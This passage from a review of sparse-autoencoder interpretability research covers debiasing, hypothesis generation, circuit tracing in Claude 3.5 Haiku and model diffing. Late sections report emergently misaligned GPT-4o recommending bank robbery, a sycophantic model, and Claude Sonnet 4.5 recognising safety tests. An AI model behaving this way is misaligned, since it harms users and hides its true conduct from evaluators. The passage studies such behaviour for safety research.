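| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using balanced labels. Features chosen by people also worked about as well as features chosen with balanced labels. The researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons, and removing neurons chosen with balanced labels still left much of the bias.

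However, the task has a much simpler solution. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on an online forum, reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group. That probe read an earlier layer than the original one, and deletion gave only 86.5% at the original layer. The post also shows that SHIFT relied heavily on individual words. Removing only the 10 unwanted features found directly after the embedding, where the model has not yet combined any words, gave 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 58.5%.

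The post concludes that the dataset is too easy, not that SHIFT is a bad method. But if SHIFT worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, it may fail on tasks where deleting a list of words isn't enough. The post suggests testing it on deception detection or on reward models, which score a model's answers during training and may reward flattery.

Marks agrees that the result weakens the evidence for SHIFT but still thinks interpretability has the most to offer on this kind of problem. Marks estimates that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in finding problems that nobody anticipated, and that most of the rest lies in overseeing what a model is doing when no data isolate it. For example, a model might say what it believes to be correct or what it expects its human judge to believe, and training data cannot separate the two if the judge's approval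 is the only label. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, because a team could put as much effort into creating the missing data as into interpretability.

SHIFT is hard to place in Peng and colleagues' scheme because it combines discovery with acting on a known concept. Finding the 67 features can expose a shortcut that the user had not noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing about the shortcut. The dictionary also helped remove gender, a known concept, from the classifier. This suggests that a dictionary can help when a concept lacks labels, as well as when it lacks a name. But a lack of labels is not enough to make an SAE the right tool. In AxBench, prompts needed no labels either and detected concepts much better than features chosen by their descriptions. An SAE is most likely to be the right tool when the user has no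 labels and also cannot find the answer in the text, because the question is *why* the model or classifier gave its output.

### Sorting old results and predicting new ones

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction between discovering unknown concepts and detecting known ones after seeing the handful of results it was meant to explain, so those results support it less than if it had predicted them. Their case for discovery rests mainly on two studies, and the same five people wrote one of them, on generating hypotheses. Labels for known concepts also make it easy to see when a detection method does worse than a baseline, but open-ended discovery has no complete answer key, so some of its apparent success could reflect weaker tests.

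Some results already fitted badly with the argument that dictionaries are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same dataset faults with an ordinary probe as with an SAE, although finding unexpected faults is a discovery task. SAEs also added little in some audits of models with planted behaviours. Rakuten's detector for personal data, however, did better with SAE features than with raw activations, although it was detecting a known concept.

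Results from 2026 have mostly supported the claim that SAEs are less useful for known concepts, in both detection and steering, although Jørgensen and Hansen made some progress on steering with well-chosen features. Peng and colleagues had noted in 2025 that better methods might make SAEs more competitive on known concepts. If that happens, their advice will have applied only to the SAEs of the time.

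The wording of the claim has also become more cautious. The 2025 title ended with "Not to Act on Known Concepts", and Peng and colleagues wrote in the abstract that the distinction "cleanly separates" the negative results from the positive ones. In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, titled *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, they dropped "cleanly" from the abstract and wrote that SAEs are especially powerful for discovery "even if" they may be less effective on known concepts. The case for discovery no longer depends on SAEs being bad at everything else, so it allows exceptions such as Rakuten's detector.

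## Discovery test: hypotheses from collections of text

Peng and colleagues base much of their case for discovery on HypotheSAEs, a method that searches a collection of texts for concepts that predict an outcome. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested it on news headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. Of the 60 hypotheses it produced, 45 were statistically significant on new data, compared with at most 24 for any of three existing methods.

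### Five steps from texts to hypotheses

1. An embedding model turns each text into a single vector. Movva and colleagues used a small OpenAI model whose vectors have 1,536 entries.
2. A TopK SAE learns a dictionary from these vectors. It trains only on the texts under study and has about a thousand features, far fewer than the SAEs in the detection tests.
3. A regression predicts the outcome from the feature strengths, with an L1 penalty adjusted so that exactly 20 features remain.
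4. For each of these features, GPT-4o compares ten texts on which it fires strongly with ten on which it fires weakly and describes the difference. It writes several descriptions, and the program keeps the one that lets GPT-4o-mini sort 200 sample texts most accurately.
5. GPT-4o-mini reads held-out texts, which played no part in the earlier steps, and marks which descriptions fit each one. A second regression tests whether these marks predict the outcome.

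The last step uses only the descriptions, so it is the kind of later check that Peng and colleagues rely on.

The size of the dictionary determines how specific its concepts are. A dictionary of 16 features for restaurant reviews might have one feature for price, while one with 32 might have separate features for high and low prices. In *HypotheSAEs*, the public code for the method, Movva recommends about 256 features for 10,000 texts, with 8 active on each text.

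Movva and colleagues also prove that a good description of a predictive feature must itself be predictive. They measure how predictive something is by its *separation*, the difference between the average outcome with it and without it. For an outcome between 0 and 1,

| separation of description − separation of feature | ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m measures how well the description and the feature agree. It is the lower of the feature's precision and recall in detecting texts that fit the description. q is close to 1 for rare concepts. Suppose headlines on which a surprise feature fires beat a rival headline 62% of the time, and other headlines do so 48% of the time. The feature's separation is the difference, 0.14. If m is 0.95 and q is 0.9, the description's separation can differ from this by at most 0.06, so it is at least 0.08.

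Real descriptions are less exact, with an average F1 score of 0.84. Since m cannot exceed F1, the typical margin is at least 0.16. All but one of the significant headline hypotheses had a separation of 0.16 or less. For effects this small, the theorem guarantees very little, and only the held-out test can show that a description is predictive.

### Searching thousands of features

A search through many features will turn up coincidences. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 500 of 10,000 features unrelated to the outcome will pass by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, which lowers the expected number of chance passes to 0.05.

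The correction also rejects most weak but real effects. Suppose the dictionary has another 50 features that are related to clicks, and each has an 80% chance of passing at the 5% threshold. The table shows how many features would pass on average if the tests are independent and the new dataset is as large as the old one.

| Procedure | Unrelated features (of 10,000) | Related features (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
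| 5% threshold | 500 | 40 |
| Threshold divided by the number of features | 0.05 | 2 |
| The 20 strongest features, with no further test | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| The same 20, tested on new data at 0.05/20 | 0.02 | 5.6 |

At the uncorrected threshold, 93% of the findings are false. The full correction removes the false findings but also 48 of the 50 real ones. Testing a shortlist on new data works better because it requires correcting for only 20 tests.

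Pooling both halves of the data and applying the full correction once would instead find about 14 of the related features. But that would test the features, while the editor wants to know whether the descriptions hold. Testing a description requires a language model to mark texts, which becomes expensive for a whole dictionary. Movva puts the cost of marking 2,000 reviews for 20 descriptions at $3.50, so 10,000 descriptions would cost about $1,750.

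HypotheSAEs shortlists 20 hypotheses and tests each at a significance threshold of 0.0025. If all 20 were coincidences, 0.05 would pass on average, so luck cannot explain 15 passes out of 20. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for a wide search at both stages, using many concepts from an SAE trained on other texts and statistical tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses.

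### Headlines, speeches and reviews

The headlines come from Upworthy, a website that showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same article. The task is to predict which of two headlines got the higher click rate. The researchers used 8,800 pairs for training and held out 4,400 for the final test. For speeches in Congress, the task is to predict the speaker's party, with 114,000 training speeches from 2005–07. For Yelp restaurant reviews, it is to predict the star rating.

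There were three competing methods. BERTopic clusters the embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its neurons. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples and asks for new hypotheses when the old ones fail. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were significant and, in brackets, how well all 20 together predicted the outcome. The bracketed figure is AUC for headlines and Congress, and R² (the share of variation explained) for Yelp.

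| Method | Headlines | Congress | Yelp | Total significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.70) | 15 (0.76) | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 8 (0.65) | 11 (0.58) | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 10 (0.64) | 12 (0.65) | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 5 (0.68) | 12 (0.78) | 20 |

HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but its strongest hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall dining experience, nearly restated the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

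Headlines that mentioned surprise or an embarrassing situation got more clicks. Those that asked the reader a question, or were about the environment or helping a community, got fewer. Each effect was small, and the best single hypothesis had an AUC of 0.58. Two of the 15 hypotheses were about surprise. Upworthy's random assignment shows that the headline affected clicks, but it doesn't show which concept in the headline was responsible, because headlines that express surprise may share some other property that attracts clicks.

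A statistically significant hypothesis can also be uninteresting. In Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted that a speaker was Republican, probably because Republicans held the majority and ran the proceedings. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to let researchers name such background factors and select features that predict the outcome after accounting for them.

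Experts had already studied both datasets, so Movva and colleagues checked whether HypotheSAEs added anything to earlier findings. An earlier study of Congress listed 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted party with an AUC of 0.61. A longer run of HypotheSAEs produced 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant, and adding these raised the AUC to 0.74. After controlling for the phrases, 28 of the 33 remained significant. The descriptions are also more specific than the phrases. For example, the phrase list links "oil companies" to Democrats, while HypotheSAEs specifies that Democrats *criticise* oil companies. On headlines, five hypotheses from an earlier study that used a language model gave an AUC of 0.59, and adding the 15 new ones raised it to 0.70.

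### What the SAE contributes

The methods differ in several ways, so HypotheSAEs could owe its lead to something other than the SAE. To check this, Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE and kept the rest of the procedure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports these results across the three datasets:

| Source of features | Significant (of 60) | Average predictive score | Average F1 of descriptions |
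|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 | 0.717 | 0.836 |
| Raw embedding entries | 30 | 0.706 | 0.545 |
| Small network trained on the outcome | 27 | 0.699 | 0.640 |
| PCA | 23 | 0.697 | 0.547 |

Even with raw embedding entries, the procedure found more significant hypotheses than any of the three competing methods. Part of the lead therefore comes from how HypotheSAEs selects and describes features. The SAE accounts for the rise from 30 to 45.

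The SAE barely improved prediction. Its main benefit was that a language model could describe its features accurately, and the descriptions overlapped less. This fits the argument that a dictionary makes the information in an activation easier to list without adding to it.

### Known topics, human ratings and cost

These counts do not measure what a method missed. To test for that, the researchers used Wikipedia articles and bills from Congress that people had sorted into narrow topics. They gave a text a positive label if it belonged to any of the five most common topics, then checked whether each method could identify those topics. They repeated the Wikipedia test with 15 topics. The table gives the average F1 score for how well each method's hypotheses picked out the texts on the true topics.

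| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

In the test with five Wikipedia topics, HypotheSAEs identified articles on *The Simpsons* with an F1 of 0.92. For roads in the northeastern United States, it proposed New York State routes, which is too narrow. For battles since 1800, it proposed historical battles in general, which is too broad, and the F1 was only 0.36. BERTopic came close to HypotheSAEs on bills, and its descriptions there were more similar to the true topics. Even the best method recovered many topics only roughly, although these were the most common topics in the data and should have been the easiest to find.

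Three researchers in computational science also rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and Congress. By majority vote, 24 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs were helpful and 29 were easy to interpret. Twenty-three were both, compared with 7 from BERTopic, the runner-up.

On the Congress data, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, including training the SAE. NLParam took 15 hours and cost $70, and HypoGeniC took almost 10 hours and cost $11, even though both used only 20,000 of the speeches. Those methods have a language model judge every training text against every hypothesis, while an SAE computes all its features for a text in one step that takes little compute. BERTopic cost 19 cents. HypotheSAEs costs about the same if GPT-4o writes just one description per feature, and it still outperforms BERTopic.

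The language models in this comparison are from 2024. Newer models can read far more examples at once and might propose better hypotheses from a prompt, but they would also write better descriptions for HypotheSAEs.

### What human raters reward

Companies train chatbots partly on *preference data*, in which people see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, adapted HypotheSAEs to find out what these choices reward. They subtracted the embedding of one answer from that of the other and trained an SAE on the differences, so that each feature stands for a way in which two answers can differ. The dictionaries had only 32 features, with about four active per pair. GPT-5 described the features, and the researchers discarded those whose descriptions did not match the feature's activity on new pairs at a Bonferroni-corrected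 threshold. For each remaining feature z, they estimated its effect on the choice while controlling for the difference in length:

chance of choosing answer A = σ(α + βz + γ × difference in length)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β measures how strongly raters favour the feature.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted the raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.672. A language model fine-tuned to predict the choices reached 0.766, so the features missed much of what raters responded to. But they achieved 84% of the improvement over guessing that the embeddings did.

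Preferences conflicted across the datasets. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Reddit users liked jokes, but the raters in HH-RLHF disliked them. Developers often mix such datasets in training, so the preferences may partly cancel out.

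Some findings are easy to misread. In one dataset, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that these answers lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A model trained on the data could still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant.

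Some raters had explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method also found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which proposes them by prompting a language model. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the LMArena votes against refusals. However, this discovery did not require an SAE. Movva, Milli and colleagues note that another group had found LMArena's conflict with safety by prompting language models and clustering the results.

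The researchers used this finding to change the training data for a model that scores answers. They took the LMArena pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest and reversed up to 1,000 of the votes. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46% (guessing gives 25%), and its other scores did not fall significantly. Once the problem was known, a prompt or an ordinary probe could also have selected these pairs.

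### Comparing datasets and models

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a largely separate group, though two of its five authors, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, had worked on DeepMind's negative results. The team passed texts through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used a ready-made SAE with 65,536 features. For each text, they kept each feature's highest strength across all tokens.

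To find what sets one dataset apart, they counted how often each feature fired:

difference = share of texts in the target dataset − highest share in any other dataset

They then relabeled the 200 features with the largest differences. A language model condensed these labels into at most ten hypotheses, and a judge checked each hypothesis on every text. In two tests where the differences were already known, film genres and tones of voice, the top features scored 0.75 and 0.8 for similarity to the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

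The team also compared Grok-4's answers to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other models. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in the question 20 percentage points more often than the others, and invited the user to continue 46 points more often. In the baselines, a language model read the answers side by side, proposed differences, and then summarised or clustered them. Across the comparisons, the baselines' hypotheses corresponded to smaller average differences in frequency than the SAE's, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. The SAE saves most when comparing many models, because its features for each answer can be reused. It tended to find specific habits, such as asking a clarifying question, while the language model proposed broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning.

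A harder task was to find concepts that unexpectedly occur together. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian with many emojis, some discussed baseball rules in slang, and some gave conservative economic opinions in academic language. The SAE method found all these combinations. A language model that read the whole collection found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

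The 65,536 features form about two billion pairs to compare. Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs that were strongly associated but had dissimilar labels, to exclude obvious ones such as "dog" and "pet". They then had a language model re-annotate a sample of texts for the two concepts in each pair. The SAE's pairs held up better than those proposed by a language model or a topic model, though someone still has to pick out the interesting ones.

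Using the same approach, the team found that maths prompts in a certain format made Tulu 3, an open language model, write "I hope it is correct". The model had learned this from its training data.

### Learning about texts and learning about models

None of these studies looked inside the system that produced the texts. The Grok-4 result came from Llama's activations, so it describes Grok-4's answers, not how Grok-4 computes them. Likewise, the headline study used an embedding model only as a tool for learning about readers' clicks.

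This makes the task easier, because a feature's description only has to identify something real in the texts. The feature need not be a concept that the reader model itself uses, so success here is not evidence that SAE features are the units a language model computes with. Learning why Grok-4 asks for clarification would require studying Grok-4's own activations.

### A retrieval agent without a dictionary

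In July 2026, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, questioned whether finding concepts requires a trained dictionary at all. They regard an SAE as a compressed copy of its training data and propose searching the data directly. Their method, HARP, stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the surrounding text. Given a new activation a, a language model acting as an agent retrieves the most similar stored activations, reads their texts and guesses what they have in common. It averages the activations that fit the guess into a direction u of length 1, then removes that direction:

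a′ = a − (a · u)u

The agent searches again with a′, finds a different theme, and repeats this until it has found enough concepts. It never sees the text that produced the activation.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP directly with an SAE. They took 200 documents each from the bills and Wikipedia collections used to test HypotheSAEs, averaged Gemma 2 9B's activations over each document, and used each method to identify its five main concepts. A language model judged how important those concepts were and how much of the document they covered. HARP scored higher than the SAE on both datasets, whether the judge used the document itself or topics people had assigned. It also beat an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The reported gain in coverage was 1.6- to 1.9-fold. The SAE's descriptions were often too general.

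The researchers compared HARP with a general-purpose Gemma Scope SAE, not with HypotheSAEs, which trains a new dictionary on each collection. This matters most for the bills, on which HARP also did poorly at first because its database contained few legal documents. The researchers fixed this by adding legal documents that did not overlap with the test. They consider this an advantage over SAEs, which need retraining. Retraining a large general dictionary is expensive, but the cheapest version of HypotheSAEs trained its small SAE on the Congress speeches and described the selected features in eight minutes for 15 cents.

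The tasks also differed. HARP described one activation at a time, while HypotheSAEs has to find which of a thousand concepts predict an outcome across thousands of texts. Balasubramanian and Feizi's test did not include an outcome to predict. HARP also needs several language model calls per activation, so running it on all 114,000 training speeches would remove the cost advantage that SAEs have over prompting. It might be more practical to run HARP only on the average difference between two groups of texts, such as speeches by Republicans and Democrats.

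HARP also did better than SAEs when the concept was named in advance. For ten AxBench concepts, the agent wrote 25 pairs of example sentences and used the average difference between their activations as a detector. This gave an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.70 for the SAE feature with the matching label. The SAE's 0.70 is close to its average in the full AxBench test.

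## Discovery test: explaining what a model computes

Two papers used dictionaries of a model's activations to explain how the model reaches its answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, handles single prompts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared GPT-4o before and after training that had made it malicious. In both papers, the features suggested an explanation, and the researchers tested it by changing the model's activations.

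### From features to a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The team trained a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the MLPs. Each of its features reads the activation at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token on average.

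Swapping the transcoder in for the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. To study one prompt, the team kept Claude's own attention patterns and added whatever the transcoder got wrong as "error nodes", so the replacement gave exactly Claude's output. The input to any feature t, before its threshold, is then a simple sum:

input to t = Σₛ (strength of s × weight from s to t)

Here s runs over the earlier active features, the prompt tokens and the error nodes. Drawing each term as an arrow gives an *attribution graph* from the prompt to the answer. The researchers removed the arrows that barely affected the answer and grouped similar features by hand.

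Each graph describes the replacement model, not Claude, so the team treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by turning features up or down in Claude itself. These tests are necessary because some features match a concept but have no effect on the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that even a feature with a clear meaning and an effect on the output may push it in different directions in different contexts.

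### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected Claude to write the second line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end.

Instead, the graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for its rhyming sound. Those rhyme features activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word. They also contributed to "like", through features that are active before comparisons, so the planned ending seemed to shape the middle of the line too.

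The researchers tested this in four ways:

- They suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyming sound at the line break, or added features for other words and sounds. The probabilities of the final words changed as the graph predicted.
- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and turned up a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.
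- They suppressed "rabbit" and looked at the middle of the line. The wording changed to lead up to "habit".
- They added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. Claude ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases.

In one of these poems, the first line ended in "light" and Claude usually wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night" as the second. With "green" turned up, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" turned up, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

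The second test checks whether the push is simply strong enough to make the model produce the word anywhere. The same push did nothing at the other tokens, which suggests that Claude uses the line break to store the planned word. The new lines also read naturally up to their new endings, so the features affect more than the last word. Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", which fits the graph because the added features act after the step that picks rhyming candidates and so bypass it.

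Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, so these tests do not show how often Claude plans.

### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph had two main routes. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other found the last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes favoured 95.

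The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such a step. Before the threshold, each of the two numbers makes its own separate contribution to a feature's input f, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature's input is the sum of a separate contribution from each number, and the feature fires when that input is above zero. If it fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two pairs have a positive total. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, because they are made up of the same four contributions, so at least one of them must be positive. The feature therefore also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No feature can recognise a sum in general directly from the two numbers, so the model needs an intermediate step.

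To test the graph, the researchers replaced the strengths of one group of features at a time with their negatives.

| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| number ends in 6 | weakened the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact; Claude answered 98 |
| number ends in 9 | Claude answered 91 |
| rough size of either number | weakened the size route and left the last-digit route alone |
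| "6 plus 9" | spread the answers over a range of about 5 |
| sum ends in 95 | spread the answers over a wider range |

The interventions support the division into two routes, but they do not establish exactly how each route calculates. Adding 9 to itself would explain why Claude's answer of 98 ends in 8, but the same reasoning would predict 92 when the "ends in 9" features are reversed, and Claude answered 91.

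The same "6 plus 9" feature also fired on texts that contained no visible sum. One was a list of academic references, where few people studying a language model's arithmetic would think to look. The feature fired where a journal's volume number ended in 6 and the year before its first volume ended in 9, so the publication year would end in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, Claude's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

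When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it mentioned none of this and described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. However, Ameisen and colleagues note that another group had already found similar rules of thumb for size and last digits by studying neurons in language models. The transcoder's main contribution was showing how these rules connect, including the table-like step between the input and the sum.

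Addition also allowed an unusually thorough check of the labels because, unlike most concepts, it could be tested on a complete set of cases. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature fired. The plots exposed several mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, the researchers had thought that a "6 plus 9" feature stood for sums ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 tended to come after it.

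### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and the researchers call them existence proofs. Each case shows that a mechanism operates in one context, but doesn't show that the mechanism is typical.

One problem is that the transcoder is an imperfect copy. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, where zero would be perfect. In a separate test on a small 18-layer model, the best replacement model, run without error nodes to correct it, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded the easiest tokens by covering only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

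Error nodes make the output match the original model's, but nobody can interpret them. When Claude refused a scrambled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. When Claude was asked to choose the year World War II ended, it picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how Claude knew that 1945 was right. By default, the graphs include only active features, so they miss cases where the important step was switching a feature off.

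A transcoder that matches a model's activations may still compute them differently from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose workings are known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and common sparsity penalties can favor this replacement. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible example in an analogy about Copenhagen. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer.

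Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely the replacement model matches the original by making the same changes to both. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The evidence for the rhyme and addition accounts therefore rests mainly on how Claude's actual answers changed. Those tests are coarse because the team usually altered whole groups of features and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

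Lindsey and colleagues accept that finding no problem this way, or through SAE searches in general, would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Comparing a model before and after training

*Emergent misalignment* is harmful behaviour that spreads far beyond the narrow task a model was trained on. Earlier researchers had found it after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that training on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects has the same effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

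Nothing in the description "bad advice about cars" explains why a model would recommend robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for concepts whose activity had changed, using an SAE with 2.1 million features that they had trained on the activations of the GPT-4o base model. This approach is known as *model diffing*:

1. They gave 44 test prompts to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and computed the change in each feature's average strength.
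2. They ranked the features by how much they had increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these in turn and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. They then adjusted the strength for each one so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the best ten.
4. They read the texts on which these ten fired most strongly.

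The feature that steered misalignment most strongly was tenth in the ranking. It fired on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data, and on jailbreaks and offensive passages in chat data. When the researchers turned up this feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm or satire, including one that fired on long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

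Steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona feature made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from the feature suppressed their misalignment. To test why fine-tuning might activate the feature, Wang and colleagues turned it up in the original model and measured how well the model predicted the fine-tuning data. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening a villainous character, which then influences answers on other subjects.

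Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. Steering misaligned models with single features reduced their rates of misalignment almost to the original levels. They traced the features to stories about villains and domination in a set of a million web documents. But texts on these themes were not enough to cause emergent misalignment. The structure of the answers, or phrasing typical of language models, was also important.

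### Which changes matter

The first step of the OpenAI search ranks features by how much they change, but a feature can change a lot without causing anything. Nine features changed more than the toxic persona feature did. The search also used prompts already known to bring out the bad behaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning datasets. The table shows where seven of the ten features placed in each ranking.

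| Feature | Rank on the 44 test prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| understatement | 249 | 322 |
| conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "what not to do" | 340 | 795 |

The four features that steered misalignment most strongly stayed in the top 100, so an auditor could have come across them by reading 100 feature labels, without knowing what had gone wrong. Deciding which of the 100 mattered would have been harder, because the steering test requires a way to recognise bad behaviour.

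Ranking by increase also misses features that became weaker. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature whose activity fell more than any other feature's in misaligned models. Turning it back up reduced their misalignment to below 1%.

In a follow-up, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked features by their estimated effect on an answer. For a feature with direction d, they computed

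attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The first factor, with its minus sign, estimates how much more likely the answer would become if the feature were stronger. The second measures how far the activation lies above average in the feature's direction. A feature gets a high score only if it could promote the answer and is unusually active. Dupre la Tour and Mossing then took the difference in this score between a bad and a good answer to the same prompt.

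For a model trained on wrong health information, they used 35 such pairs. The top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by change in activity, and their average effect was larger. Attribution also needs only one model, so it works when no earlier version is available for comparison, but it does need examples of the bad behaviour.

They then applied it to a second problem, a model that sometimes agreed with users when it should not have. The top feature was the same as before, one that fired on heated political argument. Of the features they tested, it was the strongest cause of each problem. The overlap was surprising, and neither problem's description would have suggested looking for this feature.

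### Signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic made a similar comparison before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Its researchers took prompts from their safety tests and compared feature activity on them at different stages of training. Some features related to fake or contrived situations had grown more active, a sign that the model had become better at recognising tests. This mattered because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is.

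Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote in its answers that it thought it was being tested, so the dictionary was not the only source of this suspicion. The feature comparison added evidence that this recognition had grown during training and might be present even when the model did not mention it. The dictionary was less useful for suppressing the recognition. Google DeepMind noted that it did no better at this than a simple steering vector.

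### From discovery to detection

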